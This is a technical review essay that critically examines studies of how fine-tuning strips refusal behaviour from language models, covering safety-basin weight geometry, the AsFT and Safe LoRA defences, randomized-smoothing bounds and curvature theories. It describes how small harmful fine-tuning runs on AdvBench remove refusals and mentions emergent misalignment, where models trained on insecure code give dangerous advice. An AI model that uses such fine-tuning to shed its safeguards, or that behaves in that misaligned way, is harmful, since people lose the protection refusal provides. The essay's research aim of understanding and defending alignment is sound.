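The mixed run used twice as many examples as the run with 100 harmful ones and lasted ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of five, so the model processed four times as many examples, counting repeats. It still refused almost every harmful request, so the amount of training alone does not explain the loss of refusal. The safe examples also teach refusal directly, so this result doesn't show that they preserved the model's original refusals. Peng's group do not report how often the mixed models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would have done just as well on this test.

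### Plotting a training run

Peng's group explain these results by saying that harmful fine-tuning drags a model out of its safety basin, while the mixed data keeps it inside. To show this, they saved the weights after every epoch and projected them onto the line from the original model to the final one. If θ₀ is the original weights, θ_T the final weights and d = θ_T − θ₀, the position of the weights θ_t on this line is

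α_t = (θ_t − θ₀) · d / ‖d‖².

The original model is at 0 and the final one at 1. The projection discards any movement perpendicular to the line. A checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that is 3 units along the line and 4 units to the side is 5 units from the start, but the plot shows it only 3 units away. The attack success rate plotted at that point is that of a blend of the original and final models, and it matches the checkpoint's own rate only if the path is close to straight.

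The researchers chose this line because a random direction would capture almost none of the movement. They rejected principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the checkpoints vary most, as too computationally demanding with 7 billion weights. However, PCA on six sets of weights needs only the inner products between them, a six-by-six table, so it would have been feasible and would have shown whether the path bends.

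To compare the harmful and mixed runs, they drew a plane through three models: the original, the one trained on harmful data and the one trained on the mixture. One axis points to the harmful model. The other is the part of the direction to the mixed model that is perpendicular to the first axis, rescaled to the same length. On this plane, the attack success rate rises to a high level along the harmful run and is low where the mixed run ends.

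This picture restates the results in the table more than it explains them. A model that refuses 99.8 percent of harmful requests has to appear in a low region, wherever it is in weight space. The plane also doesn't contain the random directions that defined the basin. The model may have moved only a short distance, in a direction where the basin is narrow, although "dragged away" suggests a long one. Peng's group do not give the distances that would settle this.

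### Can VISAGE predict the damage?

Peng's group intended VISAGE, their score for a model's resistance to random changes in its weights, to predict how well refusal survives fine-tuning. Llama-2 has a higher score than Vicuna (85.32 versus 73.26), and it had the lower attack success rate after fine-tuning on each of three sizes of harmful dataset. But with only two models, a useless score would rank them correctly half the time, and testing three dataset sizes adds little because it compares the same two models again.

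The differences after fine-tuning are also small, at 4.0, 3.8 and 1.3 percentage points, and the paper reports one run for each condition. The two models rank in the same order by attack success rate before fine-tuning, which takes much less compute to measure. Vicuna's two published scores, 73.26 and 77.37, differ by a third of the 12-point gap between the models.

VISAGE ranks Llama-3-8B-instruct above Llama-2-7B-chat, 90.40 to 85.32 under the same system prompt, but results from another study conflict with that ranking. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on a news classification task with 10 percent harmful examples. Llama-3 then gave unsafe answers to 73.6 percent of harmful requests and Llama-2 to 17.6 percent. The two studies used different training methods and measures of safety, and one set of training settings may suit one model better than the other. Still,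 VISAGE put these models in the wrong order, and the gap in unsafe answers was wide. A proper test would fine-tune a dozen or more models in the same way and check whether VISAGE predicts the damage better than the original attack success rate does.

### Worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction they could find. For a step size α, they looked for the direction δ that maximizes

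L(θ + αδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = n,

where L measures how badly the model performs and n is the number of weights. The constraint makes αδ as long as Gaussian noise with standard deviation α. The researchers adjusted δ by gradient steps and rescaled it after each one. This finds a very bad direction but not necessarily the worst, so the results may understate the danger.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B, the scores for safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge all reached their worst values at the smallest step plotted. Such directions therefore exist, but the plots do not show how short a step is enough to cause this. If the points are spaced as in the random-noise data for Qwen2.5-7B, the first is at α = 0.0005, a distance of about 42, which is hundreds of times longer than some fine-tuning updates.

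An attacker wants the model to stop refusing but remain competent, so the directions from fine-tuning are more relevant than those that ruin the model's abilities as well.

### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Chen's group compared three fine-tuned versions of the Qwen2.5-7B chat model. For each, they took the direction from the original weights to the fine-tuned weights, rescaled it to the length of the random noise, and tested the model at increasing distances along it.

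To test training on data similar to the original, they used Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official version of the model. The scores stayed flat over a wide region in this direction and then collapsed, much as they did in random directions. But the official training may well have included safety examples, so the similarity of the data may not be the only cause of the wide basin.

Training the model for one epoch on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers that differed more from the original data, made the flat region narrower and its edges sharper. None of the data was meant to be harmful, so training can move the weights in a riskier direction than a random one even if nobody intends to remove refusal.

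To find the harmful-data direction, they trained the model on AdvBench for ten steps. Safety collapsed quickly along this direction, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as they did along random directions. The paper's abstract states that harmful fine-tuning follows nearly worst-case directions and so degrades the model's capabilities, but these curves support that claim only for refusal.

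Another weakness of the harmful run as a test of safety is that AdvBench supplied both the training data and the test. The model learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", and it may have done so partly for AdvBench's specific requests. The result also fits the earlier finding that current safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. A test on other harmful requests, with a judge that reads the whole answer, would show how much of the loss extends beyond the opening.

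Chen's group also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues (2025) had found that models trained on code with hidden security flaws gave dangerous advice in such conversations, while models trained on secure code did not. Chen's group computed the gradient direction for each dataset and moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along it. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction than in the secure-code direction, while the basins for general knowledge were wide in both.

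They think this explains emergent misalignment, since the model can leave the safety basin while remaining competent. The result is a useful clue, but AdvBench measures refusal of harmful requests, whereas Betley's models misbehaved when answering ordinary questions. The experiment also used gradients at the starting point, and a full training run can move in other directions as it proceeds.

### How small is a small step?

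Chen's group also measured how far several versions of Qwen2.5-7B are from the chat model. The third column is the distance divided by √(7 × 10⁹), which gives a typical change per weight. The last column compares the distance with 251, the radius the group uses for the random basin.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Typical change per weight | Share of basin radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1M version | 152.06 | 0.0018 | 61% |
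| Back to the base model | 25.98 | 0.0003 | 10% |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 0.00004 | 1.3% |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.000003 | 0.1% |
| AdvBench | 0.071 | 0.0000008 | 0.03% |

The harmful update is about 3,500 times shorter than the basin's radius. It is also more than 1,000 times shorter than 84, the distance that corresponds to a noise level of 0.001. Safety was perfectly constant up to that noise level.

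We can estimate the length of the model's weight vector, which the paper does not give. A typical weight in a model of this kind has a size of around 0.02, so a vector of 7 billion weights would have a length of about 1,700. On that assumption, the harmful update changed the weights by about 0.004 percent of their length, training on Alpaca at the higher learning rate by 0.2 percent, and all the official training from the base model to the chat model by 1.5 percent. The random basin would extend to about 15 percent.

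Chen's group conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin, and they take this as support for the claim that harmless fine-tuning there preserves a model's abilities. But the harmful update is the shortest in the table, so a model can be very close to the center of the random basin and still be moving in a direction that removes refusal. Their list also includes a distance of 359 between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a DeepSeek model trained from it. If the radius of 251 also applies to the mathematics model, not every ordinary training run stays within the basin.

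The measurements do not quite establish that a step of 0.07 was enough to remove refusal. The paper gives the length of the AdvBench update and a safety curve along its direction, but not the refusal rate of the fine-tuned model. If the first point on the curve is at a distance of about 42, refusal could have failed anywhere before that. To find the threshold, researchers would need to test points in that range, including the fine-tuned model. The curve does show that refusal is much more fragile in this direction than in random ones.

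### The narrow safety basin

Yang's group give the idea of direction-dependent safety a formal definition. Let d_A be the alignment direction and d_H the harmful direction, which is the weights after fine-tuning on harmful data minus the aligned model's. The narrow safety basin is the set of points (α, β) for which

S(θ + αd_A + βd_H) ≤ threshold, with |α| ≤ ε₁ and |β| ≤ ε₂,

where S is the attack success rate and ε₁ is much larger than ε₂. In other words, the model can move a long way along the alignment direction but only a short way along the harmful one. The definition does not specify how much larger ε₁ has to be.

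An earlier version of *AsFT* reports the largest tolerated step in each direction for three models. The steps appear to be on Peng's scale, where a step of 0.01 changes each layer by 1 percent of its length.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

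The asymmetry is large in every model, and the true ratios could be larger. The researchers divided each axis of their maps into 100 steps, so each step is about 0.01 for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 and 0.018 for Qwen-2. No model's tolerance in the harmful direction exceeds its step size. If the tolerances come from the same maps, they show little more than that refusal failed within about one step.

Peng's layer-by-layer rescaling greatly magnifies changes in layers that training hardly touched. The line on the map therefore doesn't pass through the fine-tuned model unless training changed every layer by the same proportion.

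A full step backward along the alignment direction turns the chat model into the base model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between them is only 26, about a tenth of the random basin's radius. If that base model refuses much less often, as base models generally do, moving backward removes refusal sooner than moving in a typical random direction. The tolerances in the table would not show this, because the formula takes the largest safe step on either side of zero, so a model that could move far forward but hardly at all backward would still get a high score.

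### Is movement off the alignment direction dangerous?

Yang's group argue that harmful updates are mostly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and that training should therefore avoid moving the weights perpendicular to it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 500 harmful examples from each of four collections and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions and the alignment direction. It averaged 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions.

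The researchers consider this difference evidence that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction. But the two angles are 89.96 and 89.51 degrees, so random directions are almost perpendicular too. Since refusal survives large changes in random directions, being perpendicular cannot be what makes an update dangerous.

The useful comparison would be between harmful and benign fine-tuning. Yang's group say they also derived directions from benign data, but their table of cosines lists only harmful and random directions. If benign updates are just as close to perpendicular, the angle does not distinguish harmful updates from benign ones.

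The reported cosine for random directions, 0.0085, is also puzzling. It is about 850 times the typical value of 0.00001 that the formula √(2/(πn)) gives for n = 7 billion weights. The reported averages range only from 0.00848 to 0.00849, whereas the cosine between two random vectors should vary from draw to draw by about as much as its own size. Averaging over many shorter vectors, such as the rows or columns of each matrix, would explain both the large value and the narrow range. For vectors with 4,096 and 11,008 entries, the two main sizes in Llama-2-7B, the formula gives 0.012 and 0.008.

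This affects how we interpret the harmful cosine of 0.00063. If it is a single cosine over all the weights, it is about 65 times larger than chance, and harmful updates are slightly less perpendicular to the alignment direction than random ones. If it is an average of the same kind as the random figure, it is well below chance, and we would need to know why training moves the weights so little in that direction. We can't tell from the published numbers which interpretation is right.

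The researchers' measurements of effective rank are more informative. They divide the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches vectors along its main axes) by the largest one, so a low result means that a few axes dominate. The average was about 179 for harmful updates and 700 for the alignment direction, compared with a full rank of about 4,000. A better baseline is a random square matrix with 4,096 rows, whose effective rank is about 1,740. Harmful updates are still far more concentrated than a random matrix, but harmless updates might be equally concentrated, and the paper gives no figure for them.

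### A penalty on leaving the alignment direction

The AsFT method adds a penalty to the usual training loss. If ΔW is the update and C is a matrix that projects it onto the alignment direction, training minimizes

L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

where L_task is the loss on the new task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term (I − C)ΔW is the part of the update off the alignment direction. The closest comparison is Safe LoRA, which waits until fine-tuning has finished and then projects selected parts of the update onto directions associated with alignment.

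Yang's group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, mostly from AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four topics. They replaced up to 20 percent of the examples with harmful ones. The table gives the harmful score, the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a judge model classified as unsafe.

| Harmful examples in the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
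|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 16.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 17.60 | 5.60 | 4.00 |
| 15% | 24.40 | 4.20 | 6.80 |
| 20% | 46.80 | 20.00 | 6.00 |
| Average | 21.52 | 6.76 | 4.08 |

Both methods clearly protect refusal. AsFT has a lower average than Safe LoRA only because of the mixture with 20 percent harmful examples. Without that mixture, Safe LoRA averages 3.45 and AsFT 3.60. AsFT did better on the task, with an average accuracy of 83.78 percent, compared with 80.98 for Safe LoRA and 83.26 for ordinary fine-tuning.

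Small differences between methods mean little here because individual runs vary so much. When the main task was GSM8K, the harmful score after ordinary fine-tuning was 56 with 10 percent harmful examples, 34 with 15 percent and 60 with 20 percent. More harmful data should not make a model safer, so much of the dip at 15 percent is probably chance. AsFT's overall benefit is too large to dismiss as chance. With 10 percent harmful examples in the AG News data, AsFT reduced the harmful score from 73.6 to 15.2 in Llama-3-8B, from 49.2 to 5.2 in Qwen-2-7B and from 32.0 to 6.0 in Gemma-2-9B.

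### What the penalty leaves free

These results would support the narrow basin if the penalty worked by keeping the model on the alignment direction. Whether it does so depends on the matrix C, which the paper defines as

C = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ,

where D is the difference between the aligned and base weights. If D is one long list of all the weights, C leaves a single direction free out of almost 7 billion. The penalty then discourages nearly all movement, including movement in the random directions that do no harm.

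If D is instead the difference for one weight matrix, C leaves free any update whose columns are combinations of D's columns. The matrices that the researchers trained in Llama-2-7B are 4,096 by 4,096. The difference between two such trained matrices almost certainly has an inverse, which makes C the identity matrix and the penalty zero for every update. This is true even if D has a low effective rank, because very small nonzero singular values still count toward the space that its columns span.

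In practice, Yang's group replace C with a faster approximation,

Ĉ = DDᵀ / ‖D‖,

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is not a true projection. A projection multiplies each direction by 1 if it keeps it and by 0 if it removes it. The corresponding multipliers of Ĉ add up to ‖D‖, so with 4,096 rows their average is ‖D‖/4,096. For comparison, the entire chat version of Qwen2.5-7B is only 26 from its base model, so no single matrix can differ by more than that. If the differences in Llama-2 are similar, the average multiplier is below 0.01, and Ĉ keeps almost nothing in most directions.

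The penalty is then close to λ‖ΔW‖², a standard penalty on any change to the weights. A few of the strongest alignment directions may be partly exempt, but AsFT would protect refusal mainly by keeping the update small. That would be enough to explain why AsFT works, so its success would not be evidence for the narrow basin.

The other results fit this simpler explanation. As λ rose from 0 to 100 on AG News, the harmful score fell from 17.6 to 0.8 and task accuracy fell from 84.3 to 74.5 percent. We would expect both drops if a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to where it started. The GSM8K figures are less reliable because they differ between two tables. At the default λ of 1, the harmful score is 14.4 in one table and 3.2 in the other. With the penalty, accuracy rises from 23.8 to 26.0 percent in one table and falls from 26.0 to 23.8 percent in the other.

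Yang's group also tried the reverse, penalizing movement along the alignment direction and leaving other movement free. Harmful scores stayed high at every penalty strength. They conclude that the choice of direction matters, but this penalty restricts almost none of the possible updates, so it would do little even if the alignment direction had no special role. The paper doesn't compare against two better controls, which would replace D with a random matrix of the same size or penalize all movement equally.

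A variant of the method provides better evidence that direction matters. It is meant for cases where the base model is unavailable, so it uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers fine-tuning away from them. On AG News, this reduced the average harmful score from 21.5 to 12.4 with no loss of accuracy. The variant is less effective than the original method, but it targets directions chosen for their harm and should leave most other movement free. If it does, some of the danger lies in directions that different harmful datasets share.

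## Mathematical accounts of why direction matters

High-dimensional geometry is enough to explain why refusal survives large random changes to the weights but not much smaller changes in a chosen direction. It does not explain why training on harmless data would move the weights in a direction that weakens refusal. A second account attributes this to the curvature of the training loss, but its proof has a gap and its experiments do not measure the effect it depends on. Neither account predicts which layers matter for refusal.

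### A flat boundary close to the model

Suppose that, for one harmful request, a flat boundary divides weight space into models that refuse and models that comply. Let r be the distance from the aligned model to the boundary, and let u be a vector of length 1 that points straight at it. A change Δ to the weights removes refusal when

u · Δ > r.

An attacker who knows u can remove refusal with a step of length r. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of n weights has a length of about σ√n, but it typically moves the model only about σ along u. The noise removes refusal with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is about one in six when σ = r, and the noise is then about √n times as long as the attacker's step. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion weights, √n is about 87,000.

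*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved the √n relation for changes to a classifier's inputs rather than its weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended it to Gaussian noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives some evidence that real boundaries are flat enough for the relation to hold. It found that, in image classifiers, the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error roughly fit a flat boundary. The proofs apply to any list of numbers, including weights, but the measurements on images don't carry over to weights.

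Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the best step only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the full n dimensions. That step has to be about √(n/m) times as long as r, which is only ten times as long when m is 1 percent of n. Restricting fine-tuning to a small random subspace of the weights would therefore give little protection if the shortest harmful step is tens of thousands of times shorter than tolerable noise.

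### From tolerance of noise to a guarantee

Chen and colleagues reason in the other direction. They start from a model's measured tolerance of noise and derive a limit on the damage that any update of a given length can do. Their method, randomized smoothing, comes from work on image classifiers, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible form of the guarantee. Applied to weights, it is

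E[S(θ + Δ + ε)] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ).

Here θ is the original weights, Δ is the update from fine-tuning and ‖Δ‖ is its length. The noise ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every weight, and E averages over many draws of it. S is a score between 0 and 1, in this case the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and p is the average score of noisy copies before the update. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula converts p into standard deviations, subtracts the length of the update in units of σ, and converts the result back into a score.

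For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen's group give σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9. They state the noise level inconsistently, so the example is more reliable as an illustration than as a measurement. Noise at this level has a length of about 0.003 × √(7.6 × 10⁹), or 260, and leaves average safety at 90 percent or more. The formula gives the following guarantees for a chosen step.

| Length of the chosen step | Guaranteed average safety |
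|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
| 0.0038 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.071 (the AdvBench fine-tuning run) | practically 0% |

The guarantee drops to 50 percent at a step about 68,000 times shorter than the noise. Cohen and colleagues derived the formula by finding the arrangement of safe and unsafe regions that makes a given step most damaging for a fixed p. This worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the step, which is also the simplest case. No better guarantee is therefore possible from p and σ alone.

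The table gives lower limits, so refusal may survive much larger weight changes. The official 1M version of Qwen2.5-7B is 152 away from the original, about 40,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 50 percent, yet safety stayed flat over a wide region in that direction. Chen's group make the same point, and note that all the fine-tuning runs they measured ended outside the guaranteed region, whose size they put at 0.01. With σ = 0.003, a 50 percent guarantee at that distance requires p to be about 0.9996 instead of 0.9.

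More testing would not extend the guarantee far enough to cover harmful fine-tuning. Even if all 100,000 samples that Chen's group used to estimate p were safe, the 50 percent guarantee at their confidence level would end at a step of about 0.012, while the AdvBench update has a length of 0.071. Covering that update with p = 0.9 would require a σ of about 0.055, nearly three times the size of a typical weight. Training can enlarge basins, but it would have to enlarge this one 18-fold.

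The guarantee also applies only to the average over noisy copies of a model. People normally deploy the model without noise, and that model could fail even if nearly all the noisy copies around it refuse. Chen's group suggests deploying one randomly drawn noisy copy instead. They cite a theorem that bounds how far a single copy's score can be from the average, but the bound depends on a limit to how fast the score can change as the weights change. A score based on counting safe and unsafe answers has no such limit, because it jumps whenever an answer switches between the two, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. They report that in practice one copy scores about the same as the average.

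### Why short harmful steps are hard to avoid

The smoothing guarantee rules out failures of the noise-averaged model within a very short step, while a related theorem limits how far away the nearest failure can typically be. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved that, for data on a high-dimensional sphere, any model's error rate limits the average distance to its nearest error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the corresponding result for Gaussian noise, and we can apply it to weights. Suppose 10 percent of noisy copies with σ = 0.003 answer a certain harmful request. Then at least half of all noisy copies are within 0.0038 of a setting of the weights that answers it, regardless of the shape of the unsafe region. If one copy in a million answers the request, that distance grows only to 0.014.

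This calculation applies to noisy copies, and the original model could be farther from failure. Still, it suggests that short harmful steps are normal in large models. The same calculation works for arithmetic or general knowledge, so it cannot explain why fine-tuning on AdvBench destroyed refusal and left mathematics intact. The training data can explain this, because the gradient on harmful answers points in a direction that makes those answers more likely, and nothing in the data pushes the model to get sums wrong.

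The AdvBench update also did not have to point straight at the boundary to remove refusal. If the boundary were flat and 0.0038 away, an update of 0.071 would cross it with a cosine of only 0.054 to u, or an angle of about 87 degrees. That cosine is still almost 6,000 times the typical value for a random direction.

### Where the flat picture fails

A flat boundary does not fit the outer edge of the measured basins. A straight line through the model can cross a flat boundary on only one side of the model, but Peng's maps show refusal failing on both sides. Noise could also push at most half of all copies across a flat boundary, yet attack success rates outside the basin are near 100 percent. The edge in random directions is therefore probably not the boundary that harmful fine-tuning crosses, and we can infer little about r from its position.

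The boundary also has to be extremely flat. If it curves around the model like the inside of a sphere of radius R, moving the model a distance L sideways brings it closer to the boundary by about L²/(2R). For noise of length 260 not to reach a boundary that starts 0.0038 away, R has to be roughly 9 million, about 5,000 times the estimated length of the model's weight vector. Strong curvature in a few directions would matter little because noise hardly moves the model in them, but the average curvature over all directions has to be tiny. Fawzi and colleagues use a stricter condition in their proof, limiting the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

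Each harmful request can have its own boundary. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples removed about 85 percent of its other refusals. If the boundaries faced in unrelated directions, that training would have left most of those refusals almost untouched, so the boundaries must face in similar directions. High dimension does not explain this similarity, but a mechanism shared by many refusals would.

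The geometry also does not show which layers contain that mechanism. The smoothing guarantee treats all the weights as one list, so shuffling them between layers would not change it. In the flat picture, the shortest harmful step has length r and direction u. A harmful step confined to one layer must be at least r/c long, where c is the length of the part of u in that layer. If u is spread evenly over 32 layers, c is 1/√32 and the step must be at least 5.7 times as long as r. If u lies entirely in one layer, a step of length r in that layer is enough. Refusal is fragile in both cases. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers could search for the shortest harmful step within each layer separately.

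### How harmless training might find a harmful direction

Fine-tuning on mathematics or ordinary instructions often weakens a model's safety, even though it isn't directed at the boundary of the safety basin as training on harmful answers is. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions, we might expect these updates to miss them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why they often affect those directions anyway.

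They define safety loss as the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the original model already gives every answer exactly its ideal probability. No small change can then improve safety, and for a small update Δ the loss is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in each direction, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the safety loss.

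In a model with n weights, a random step of length η causes an average safety loss of η² × trace(F)/(2n), where the trace is the sum of the curvatures. If k sensitive directions have curvature λ and all others have none, this average is k/n of the loss from an equally long step along one sensitive direction. A random step must therefore be √(n/k) times as long to do the same damage. With ten sensitive directions and 7.6 billion weights, that is about 28,000 times as long. This resembles the result for a flat boundary, but here safety declines smoothly, and moving either way along a sensitive direction reduces it.

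Fine-tuning updates are not random. Springer and colleagues argue that they can turn toward the sensitive directions even if training starts at right angles to them. Their argument requires three conditions, together called the Alignment Instability Condition: safety depends mainly on a few directions with high curvature, the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later gradients toward them.

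A model with two weights shows how this works. Let x be a weight that improves the new task and y a weight on which safety depends, both starting at 0. Suppose the task loss is

L = −x − cxy,

where c measures the coupling between them. At the start, moving y does nothing for the task, so training changes only x. As x grows, the term cxy makes an increase in y useful too. Under gradient descent with very small steps, x grows at a rate of about 1 and y at a rate of cx. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the safety loss is ½λy², it comes to

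λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by 16. (Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.) The general derivation follows the same route. If g is the initial gradient of the task loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives, the weights move by

−tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms.

By assumption, the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The second term has a component there if Hg points partly into them. Displacement in those directions then grows with t², and since safety loss grows with the square of displacement, it grows with t⁴. If the data's gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, as it presumably does for harmful data, displacement is proportional to t and safety loss to t².

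### Gaps in the fourth-power law

The argument is sound in the two-weight model, but the general proof is incomplete. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance moved, and that distance is roughly proportional to t. Springer and colleagues therefore obtain a lower limit of a t⁴ term minus a t³ term, and conclude that the safety loss grows at least as fast as t⁴. But when t is small, the t³ term can exceed the t⁴ term, which makes the lower limit negative and leaves the conclusion unproven.

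We can partly repair this under the paper's own assumptions. If the original model is ideal, the safety loss can never be negative, which rules out cubic terms along directions with no curvature. With no initial overlap, the largest remaining terms are of order t⁴, so it is natural to expect the loss to grow at that rate. But these terms can cancel, so growth that fast is not guaranteed. If the region of zero safety loss is a curved valley and training follows its floor, the loss will grow more slowly than t⁴ or not at all.

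The law also holds only for a limited period. Even a small initial overlap causes displacement proportional to t, which at first is larger than the t² term. The safety loss therefore first grows as t² and can grow as t⁴ only once the bend dominates. Later, terms that the approximation ignores dominate. The sensitive directions can also rotate during training, and in the appendix the bound still holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. A minor discrepancy is that the constant is λγ² in the main text but γ² in the appendix. The appendix version appears to be right, because the definition of γ, the coupling strength, already includes the curvature of the safety loss.

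The assumption of an ideal starting model is strong. A model that still answers a few harmful requests can become safer through a small change, so its safety loss has a slope at the starting point. The paper's weaker alternative assumption also excludes such a slope. If there is a slope, safety can rise or fall in proportion to t from the first step. The claim that degradation is inevitable therefore depends on the three conditions, and whether a particular fine-tuning run meets them is an empirical question.

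### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them by random projection to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and found that a few eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix dominated. This is weak evidence that safety has few sensitive directions, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions matter. The steep decline among those 100 is more informative, but it needs a comparison with answers unrelated to safety.

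They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, and a judge model rated the harmfulness of the answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
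| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning often increased harmfulness in these experiments, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama lowered the score slightly, to 1.10. This contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

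For each run, the researchers also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the compressed weight changes. When all the weights were trained, bad advice and harmful answers had similar scores, and benign data had lower ones. The chosen Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the bad advice, but their scores were not clearly different from those of benign data. With LoRA, overlap did not clearly track harmfulness.

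Even a perfect correlation would not confirm that training bends toward the sensitive directions. The overlap score uses the total change in the weights at the end of training, so it would be just as high for an update that pointed in those directions from the start. The score also can't be computed until training is finished, which makes it less useful for prediction, although the researchers present it as a way to assess risk before deployment.

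These experiments do not test the coupling condition or the t⁴ curve. Testing the condition requires only the product Hg, which researchers can approximate from two gradients taken a short distance apart. They could then check how much of Hg lies in the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues say that the necessary second derivatives take too much computation, which is true of the full matrix H but not of Hg. Measuring safety loss at several early points in training would show whether it rises 16-fold when the time doubles.

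### Curvature in particular layers

The derivation of the fourth-power law is the same whether the sensitive directions combine weights from every layer or lie within one. In the paper's measurements, the eigenvalues decline in much the same way in every layer.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for differences between layers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on up to about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, then fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. In the versions with the most safety training, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 59.6 percent for Llama and to 67.5 percent for Qwen.

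Part of their study bears on the idea that updates which start out harmless later curve toward directions that weaken safety. They used two published methods to select 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In three versions of Llama, training on these examples still produced attack success rates of 53 to 71 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. The curvature account predicts this, since low initial overlap would only delay the damage. But the selected examples may still overlap with the sensitive directions from the start, and even a small overlap could be enough to cross the safety boundary if it is very close.

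For each weight matrix, Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. Extra safety training reduced it about 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix but kept falling in the middle layers. The same measurement for science questions rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a route near the output that turns recognition of harm into refusal.

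The 100-fold drop may mean only that the model had become more confident, so it may not contradict the claim that alignment creates sharp curvature. The researchers computed curvature from the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, this gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks tenfold and its square 100-fold, even if the weights' influence on the choice has not changed. The prompts came from the safety training set, so the model was probably very confident. Part of the later increase in curvature may likewise be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Confidence alone would not explain why curvature rose in the last layer and fell in the middle ones, so that contrast is better evidence than the size of either change.

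A patching experiment by Guo and colleagues provides little evidence about where in the network fine-tuning changed the model's tendency to refuse. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activation after the last layer with the safe model's activation, which restored 96.9 percent of the difference between the two models' tendency to refuse at the first token. The model chooses that token from this activation alone, apart from a final normalization and conversion into token probabilities, so replacing it should restore nearly the whole difference wherever the change occurred.

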